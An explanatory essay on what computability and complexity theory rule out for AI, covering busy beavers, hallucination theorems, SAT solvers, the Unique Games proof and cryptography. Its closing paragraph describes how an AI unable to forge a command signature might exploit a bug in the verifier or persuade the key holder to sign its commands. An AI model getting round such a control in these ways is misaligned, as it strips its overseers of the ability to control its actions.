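The machine stops if its sequence ever has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers appear about equally often, as they seem to, stopping becomes less likely as the sequence goes on. The wiki calls such machines "probviously" non-halting. Nobody has proved that this one never stops, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a question about repeated multiplication and division that has been open since the 1930s.

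Larger machines can represent better-known problems. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that stops exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. Someone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running this machine for that many steps. A 15-state machine stops exactly when a conjecture of Paul Erdős about powers of 2 written in base 3 is false. The published machine for the Riemann hypothesis had 744 states, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, a September 2026 preprint by Joseph Shunia presents one with 120.

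### Where standard set theory stops

Some machines run forever, but the standard axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, can't prove that they do. One example uses ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Leaving out that axiom doesn't change which halting questions can be settled. The machine searches through all possible proofs from ZF and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF can't prove this, because such a proof would amount to a proof of ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

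If a machine with n states never stops but ZF can't prove that it never stops, then ZF can't prove the value of BB(n) either. Suppose ZF proved that BB(n) = b. It can also prove that the machine is still running after b steps, since this takes only a long simulation. Together, these two results would prove in ZF that the machine never stops, which contradicts the assumption.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known machines of this sort. These are some of them:

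| States | Date | Found by | Formal check listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | No |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | No |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | No |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | No |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Yes |

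Claude helped formalise the last three in Rocq. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), someone used an OpenAI model in November to find a 192-state machine for a different theory, New Foundations. The machine doesn't beat the record for ZF, because ZF can prove that it never stops.

ZF stops proving busy beaver values somewhere between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this happens by 20 states, and later suggested 7, 8 or 9 in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. As he explains in *Busy Beaver Updates*, BB(n) is a definite whole number for every n, including 215, even though ZFC can't prove its values beyond some point.

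### What more intelligence can gain

More intelligence helps to settle whether individual machines halt. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the list of undecided six-state machines shrank from 1,064 entries on 28 July 2026 to 608 by 30 October, counting equivalent machines once. The wiki attributes much of the faster progress in September to AI solvers. A more capable system might well settle hundreds more, perhaps including Antihydra.

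Understanding a machine doesn't always reveal whether it halts. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system on Gemini that looks for patterns in a machine's run, proposes a rule that describes many steps at once, and proves the rule in Lean. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that the system found and proved new rules for 11 six-state machines. Nobody knows yet whether any of the 11 halts.

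A system that reasons only from ZF can't prove the value of BB(215), however intelligent it is. It could adopt a stronger axiom, such as "ZF is consistent", which immediately implies that the 215-state machine never stops. But the new axioms wouldn't settle whether some larger machine stops, and the system would have no general method for telling which axioms are true. A false axiom could mislead it without ever producing a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the added axiom "ZF is inconsistent", and from these axioms the system would wrongly conclude that the 215-state machine stops.

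A system's size also limits what it can compute, whatever axioms it uses. Suppose an AI and all its data fit into a Turing machine with a billion states, and it can correctly compute BB(2,000,000,000). We can add a few hundred states that make it compute this number, count up to it and then stop. The new machine has far fewer than two billion states but runs for more than BB(2,000,000,000) steps before it stops, which is impossible. A larger AI may compute more values, but every AI has some n beyond which it can't, unless it receives more information from outside.

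The same limits apply to an AI that designs its own successors. No method can correctly judge the safety of every possible successor, but the AI can restrict itself to designs it can prove safe. More intelligence would help it find useful designs of that kind.

### Does computability make language-model errors inevitable?

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no computable language model can avoid this if people use it as a general problem solver. They represent the truth as a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and count any model output that differs from the function's as a hallucination.

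The argument resembles the halting proof. List some models and questions, then choose a "truth" that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Chosen truth | no | no | yes |

Each model on the list is wrong about at least one question. The list can be infinite, as long as an algorithm can produce it, and the argument can also show that every model on it is wrong about infinitely many questions.

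The theorem shows that for every model there is some possible truth function that it gets wrong, but this function may differ from model to model. If we fix a computable truth function first, some program calculates it without error, so the theorem doesn't imply that models must be wrong about capital cities or medicine. The definition of hallucination is also strict, since it includes a reply of "I don't know" whenever the truth function gives some other answer.

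Another argument, by Banerjee and colleagues, starts from the halting problem. A model that answers yes or no to every halting question must sometimes be wrong, but a model that, like the cautious safety checker, is allowed to say "I don't know" can avoid errors.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the errors people see in practice. A model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still almost never make a mistake in use, because the theorem doesn't determine how often those inputs come up. For example, suppose a model is right about every question of up to 10,000 characters and wrong about all longer ones. If only one question in a billion is longer, users will hardly ever see an error.

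*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) concludes from the theorem that models can't remove all their own hallucinations and so need outside help, such as a database to consult or human supervision. Both can be useful, but the theorem is a poor reason for choosing the database, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a computable system to which the theorem applies. The better reason is that a database may contain facts the model never learned.

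Xu and colleagues also consider the more realistic case of models with limited running time. An algorithm with enough time could solve every position in n × n chess, but the time hierarchy theorem implies that a model that always answers within polynomial time must get some positions wrong or decline to answer, no matter how much training data it has.

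## What computational hardness rules out for a superintelligent system

Undecidability affects few of the jobs people would give a superintelligent system. Routing a fleet of lorries, designing a molecule and finding the key to an encrypted message all involve finitely many possibilities, so a program could in principle try every one, though it might not finish in time. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm, even one invented by a superintelligent system, can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

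Some writers conclude that computational hardness puts a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. Others reply that it does little to constrain a system that needs good answers to the cases that come up in practice. Both sides can accept the same theorems, because they disagree about how often hard instances occur in tasks that matter.

### The case for a ceiling

The technologist Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems become much harder as they grow, and that designing intelligence is probably one of them. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his example, in which the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence aimed at. An AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it could then design only a successor 70 per cent as capable as itself, because doubling the effort raises the level it can reach by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2.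 With exponential difficulty, progress would stall even sooner.

Exact search best supports this view. The table gives the largest problem a machine can finish in 10¹⁸ steps, and the largest it can finish in a trillion times as many.

| Steps needed for n variables | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10³⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ (trying every assignment) | 59 | 99 |
| 2^(n/2) (Grover's search) | 119 | 199 |
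| 1.31ⁿ (better classical algorithms for 3-SAT) | 153 | 255 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a trillion times more computing power adds only 40 variables to the problems an exhaustive search can handle. Grover's quantum search algorithm at best doubles the number of variables. A better algorithm can help more than extra hardware does. If a computer can run 10¹⁸ steps, reducing the number of steps needed for n variables from 2ⁿ to 1.31ⁿ adds 94 variables, but the running time still grows exponentially.

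### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics also sets a price on computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough for about 2¹⁸¹ erasures. Suppose a machine tries every assignment to 182 variables and erases a single bit for each. It would need more than a year of the Sun's entire output, and each extra variable would double the amount. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10²² years of sunlight.

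Landauer's limit is lower at lower temperatures. A computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero could erase a hundred times as many bits with the same energy, enough to search problems with six or seven more variables. More importantly, the limit applies only to erasing bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can run any program reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results, and no minimum energy per step is known for such a machine. It would still have to take every step. The limits on energy and time don't rule out an algorithm that finds the answer without searching through every possibility.

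### The case that hardness hardly matters

Gwern breaks the ceiling argument into steps and considers each one doubtful. The argument is that most tasks are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances, and the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones. The best agent would therefore gain only slightly, and slight gains would have small long-term consequences.

Naam's model, for instance, assumes a fixed amount of computing. An AI that needed more computing to find the next improvement could use more machines, and it could always copy itself to produce an equally capable AI. Improvement could also matter without continuing forever, since it might stop well above the human level.

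Small gains can also have large consequences. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, with the 2016 version of the program Komodo, rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would plausibly restrict human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not an efficient way to solve NP-complete problems.

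Results in complexity theory explain why nobody expects to find a method that works for all instances of a hard problem, though they don't give a running time for any particular instance. Some people also deliberately produce the instances on which known methods fail. The online post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the bounds on AI. It argues that the theory's results mainly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit.

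### What SAT solvers can handle

NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and SAT solvers exploit the many easier ones by learning from failed guesses. Suppose a formula with 100 variables includes these three clauses:

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

If the solver tries a = true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, and the third clause then fails. The solver therefore adds a new clause, ¬a, which rules out all 2⁹⁹ assignments in which a is true. Formulas from engineering contain many such chains of forced values, so a solver may need to make very few guesses.

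In 2012 Jussi Rintanen translated planning tasks, such as scheduling a satellite's observations, into formulas. According to figures quoted by Gwern, his planner found a plan by solving a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. It never had to undo a guess. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams says people solve SAT "all the time in practice", especially to verify that systems work correctly.

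The same programs can fail on much smaller formulas. One formula states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two in the same hole. It has only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps needed to refute such formulas by resolution, the rule of reasoning behind most solvers, grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person sees the answer at once by counting. A more intelligent system can therefore make a hard instance easy by finding the right method, but nobody knows a method that makes every formula easy. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable have no obvious pattern to exploit, and a solver that handles millions of variables in engineering problems can fail on a random formula with a few hundred.

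Some large travelling salesman problems can also be solved exactly. William Cook and colleagues found a walking tour of 49,687 British pubs, about 64,000 kilometres long, and proved that no tour is shorter. The number of possible tours has more than 200,000 digits, so they calculated a single lower bound on the length of every possible tour and showed that theirs matches it.

*Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021) describes Optiland, Fortnow's name for a world where people can solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice while cryptography survives. The name is a play on Impagliazzo's Pessiland. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that AI and other advances had already brought us there. Optiland is compatible with P ≠ NP, because the instances people want to solve needn't be the ones that cryptography relies on.

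### Superhuman play without perfect play

In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that Go under Japanese rules, like chess, takes exponential time to solve when generalized to n × n boards. Yet programs have played both games far better than any person for years. The theorems apply to algorithms that are always right on boards of unlimited size, while a program can beat a champion on an ordinary board by making fewer mistakes.

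Gwern disputes Nathan Myhrvold's argument that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on them need never fear for their jobs. Myhrvold cited chess and Go as things AI does well, but the general forms of these games are as hard as many of the problems he had in mind.

Superhuman play can still have serious gaps. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend. KataGo is very good at the positions that arise in normal play, but an opponent can look for positions where it goes wrong.

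### Approximation and the number 0.878

A system can also settle for a nearly optimal answer. Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 cities that by 2007 was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. For some problems, an algorithm can guarantee how close its answer will be to the optimum.

Take Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so as to cut the most links. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm with three steps:

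1. Replace each point with an arrow of length 1. A link whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
2. Find the arrows with the highest total score. A method called semidefinite programming does this in polynomial time, to any accuracy needed.
3. Slice through the centre at random and group the points by the side their arrows are on.

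If all the arrows lie along a single line, the score equals the number of links cut. So the highest score is at least as large as the best cut.

For five points linked in a ring, the best cut cuts four links, because a trip round the ring must change sides an even number of times. The best arrangement of arrows puts neighbours 144° apart, so each link scores 0.905 and the total is 4.52. A random slice separates two arrows 144° apart with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so it cuts 5 × 0.8 = 4 links on average. Since four is the maximum, every slice achieves it.

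Other networks have other angles, and the guarantee depends on the worst one:

| Angle between the arrows | Score of the link | Chance of cutting it | Chance divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 134° | 0.847 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio is never below about 0.878, so on every network the algorithm cuts, on average, at least 87.8 per cent as many links as the best cut does.

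Håstad's ⅞ threshold for 3-SAT shows that approximation guarantees can have a sharp limit. For Max-Cut, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives 16/17, or about 94.1 per cent, as the lowest ratio that researchers had proved NP-hard to beat. This left open whether a cleverer algorithm could guarantee a ratio between 87.8 and 94.1 per cent, such as 90 per cent.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

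In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap and many others. It concerns unique games, in which each point of a network gets one of R colours. Each link has a rule that allows, for any colour at one end, exactly one colour at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible.

For example, suppose a unique game has five colours, numbered 0 to 4, with 0 following 4. Three points are linked in a triangle, and the rule on each link is that the next point must have the colour one step after the previous point's. Going round the triangle adds three steps, which never returns to the starting colour, so at most two of the three rules can hold. Max-Cut is also a unique game, with two colours and a rule on every link that the two linked points must have different colours.

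If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. Choose a colour for one point, let the rules determine the rest, and try another colour if this leads to a conflict. The method breaks down when even a few rules have to fail, because one bad link can spread the wrong colour everywhere. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) states the conjecture formally. In essence, for every small ε > 0 and a large enough number of colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

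- Some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules.
- No colouring satisfies more than a fraction ε of them.

With ε = 0.01, a fast algorithm couldn't reliably satisfy even 2 per cent of the rules in networks where 99 per cent can be satisfied, unless P = NP.

In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell announced that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio above 0.878 for Max-Cut. Their argument relied partly on a second conjecture, which was proved the following year. Prasad Raghavendra later showed that, if Khot's conjecture is true, a form of semidefinite programming gives the best possible guarantee for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many local constraints as possible.

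Many specialists doubted the conjecture, partly because Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a subexponential algorithm for unique games in 2010, when none was known for 3-SAT. Opinion changed in 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others proved a weaker version. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes this as getting halfway and quotes Barak, until then a prominent doubter, calling it "very strong evidence" that the conjecture is true.

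### The proof of October 2026 and its review

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released what it says is a full proof, along with hundreds of other AI-written manuscripts. Rumours had reached Minzer on 11 September. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the rumours led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

Proofs of this kind usually write each colour as a long string of bits, so that a few random checks can detect cheating. In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the release, Xie (2026) identifies a new encoding as the central idea. The encoding's random noise rarely affects an honest string but exposes a large class of dishonest ones. The last part of the argument can then use a theorem from the 2018 work.

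The proof has a Lean certificate, but a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, paying particular attention to the definition of NP-hardness. Xie reports that, as of 11 October, OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked". Xie didn't rerun the Lean check.

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the problem for many years. After a first look, she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with confusing citations and an encoding unlike the ones specialists use. She also noted that OpenAI had direct proofs of the best possible hardness results for Max-Cut and other constraint problems that don't rely on the conjecture.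 If those proofs are correct, the 0.878 threshold would hold even if the proof of the conjecture contained an error.

These thresholds are also about the worst case. If the results are correct and P ≠ NP, even a superintelligent system can't write a polynomial-time program that guarantees 88 per cent of the best cut on every network. It can still do better on a particular network, as Goemans and Williamson's algorithm does on the ring of five.

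### Proof search as an NP problem

Mathematics is a good test of the two views, because finding a proof of limited length is an NP problem. The problem is to decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can check a supposed proof line by line in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-complete for standard axioms such as ZFC, because SAT can be translated into it. Given a formula, we ask whether there is a short proof that it has a satisfying assignment. If a satisfying assignment exists, writing it down and checking each clause gives a short proof. If none exists and the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof.

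Gödel raised this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, 15 years before Cook's paper. He asked how fast the number of steps needed grows with n. If it grew only as n or n², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

Even a superintelligent system can't find long proofs by exhaustive search, because a single page of 3,000 characters, each one of 100 symbols, can contain 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different texts. Yet in 2026 AI systems found proofs hundreds of pages long. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI's proof of the first part of the Millennium Prize problem on this theory is 1,147 pages long, and its Lean version is about a million lines. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November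 after comparing the formal statement with the problem, though they don't claim to fully understand the written proof.

Finding such proofs can take little computing time and money. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the October results came from trying about 4,000 problems, with an average of three hours of computing per solution found. OpenAI said that finding the solutions to ten problems it announced in August cost roughly $2,000 in total, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

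Many famous problems had proofs that were much easier to find than people had thought. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credits the model's patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques. A person would have had to bet that Erdős was wrong, spend a long time on the problem and know a specialised part of number theory. The Yang–Mills proof likewise extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the other half of the problem.

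These successes don't show that proof search is easy in general. Mathematicians choose problems that seem important and connected to known ideas, and companies choose which results to announce. The October release had 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempts, or roughly 9 per cent if each family counts as one problem. The published results of an earlier experiment include its failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how four mathematicians gave 67 problems to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system. It improved slightly on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. A failed search doesn't show whether a short proof exists.

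Some statements also have very short proofs that nobody knows how to find. One example, for a message encrypted with a 256-bit key, is the statement "some key turns this text into that one". The 32-byte key is the proof, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second. As far as anyone has shown publicly, the systems that write thousand-page proofs can't find this key if the cipher is well designed.

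### Which important tasks consist of hard instances?

Whether hardness limits a superintelligent system therefore depends on where its problems come from.

| Task | Source of the instances | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Checking chip designs | Engineers, who build in regular structure | Solvers handle very large formulas |
| Planning routes | Geography and customers | Answers within a fraction of a per cent of the best |
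| Predicting protein shapes | Evolution, which favours proteins that fold reliably | AI predicts many shapes accurately |
| Playing Go | An opponent who wants the program to fail | Superhuman play, with gaps that an opponent can exploit |
| Breaking ciphers | Cryptographers, who want every instance to be hard | No public break of the main modern ciphers |

Naam used protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty, and simplified versions of the problem are NP-hard. But natural proteins fold in a reasonable time, so they aren't worst cases. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of their shapes nearly as accurately as experiments. A designer of new drugs or materials can likewise avoid candidates whose behaviour is too hard to calculate. For most such tasks, the evidence favours Gwern and Fortnow.

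Encryption is the clearest candidate for a task made up of hard instances. Cryptographers choose the problem, generate fresh instances at random and invite others to attack them. An approximate answer is useless, since a key with 255 of its 256 bits correct normally produces gibberish. As of late November 2026, AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption algorithm, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

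But nobody has proved that these ciphers are hard to break, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show it either. The limit on code-breaking is therefore a conjecture about particular systems, and a more intelligent attacker might find a flaw that others have missed. Public-key systems such as RSA are more vulnerable because they rely on mathematical structure that an algorithm may exploit, as Shor's does. Ciphers with a shared secret key, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), have less of this structure. Tamindir reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model developed an attack on a simplified version of AES. Attacking a simplified version is a common first step in studying a cipher, and this attack does not break full AES.

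The one-time pad, an old encryption method, is safe against any amount of computing. It adds a random key as long as the message and never uses the key again. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same encrypted text, so the text reveals nothing but the length. Even a proof that P = NP, with a fast algorithm, wouldn't help an attacker. The drawback is that the two parties must first share a secret key as long as all the text they will ever send.

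An attacker who can't break a cipher may be able to get round it. Gwern lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks attributed to the US National Security Agency or that people have used elsewhere, including stealing private keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting software faults. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important parts of a system's security. Using cryptography to control an AI has the same weakness. If a machine accepts only commands with a valid digital signature, an AI that can't forge one might still find a bug in the program that checks signatures, or persuade the person who holds the key to sign its commands.
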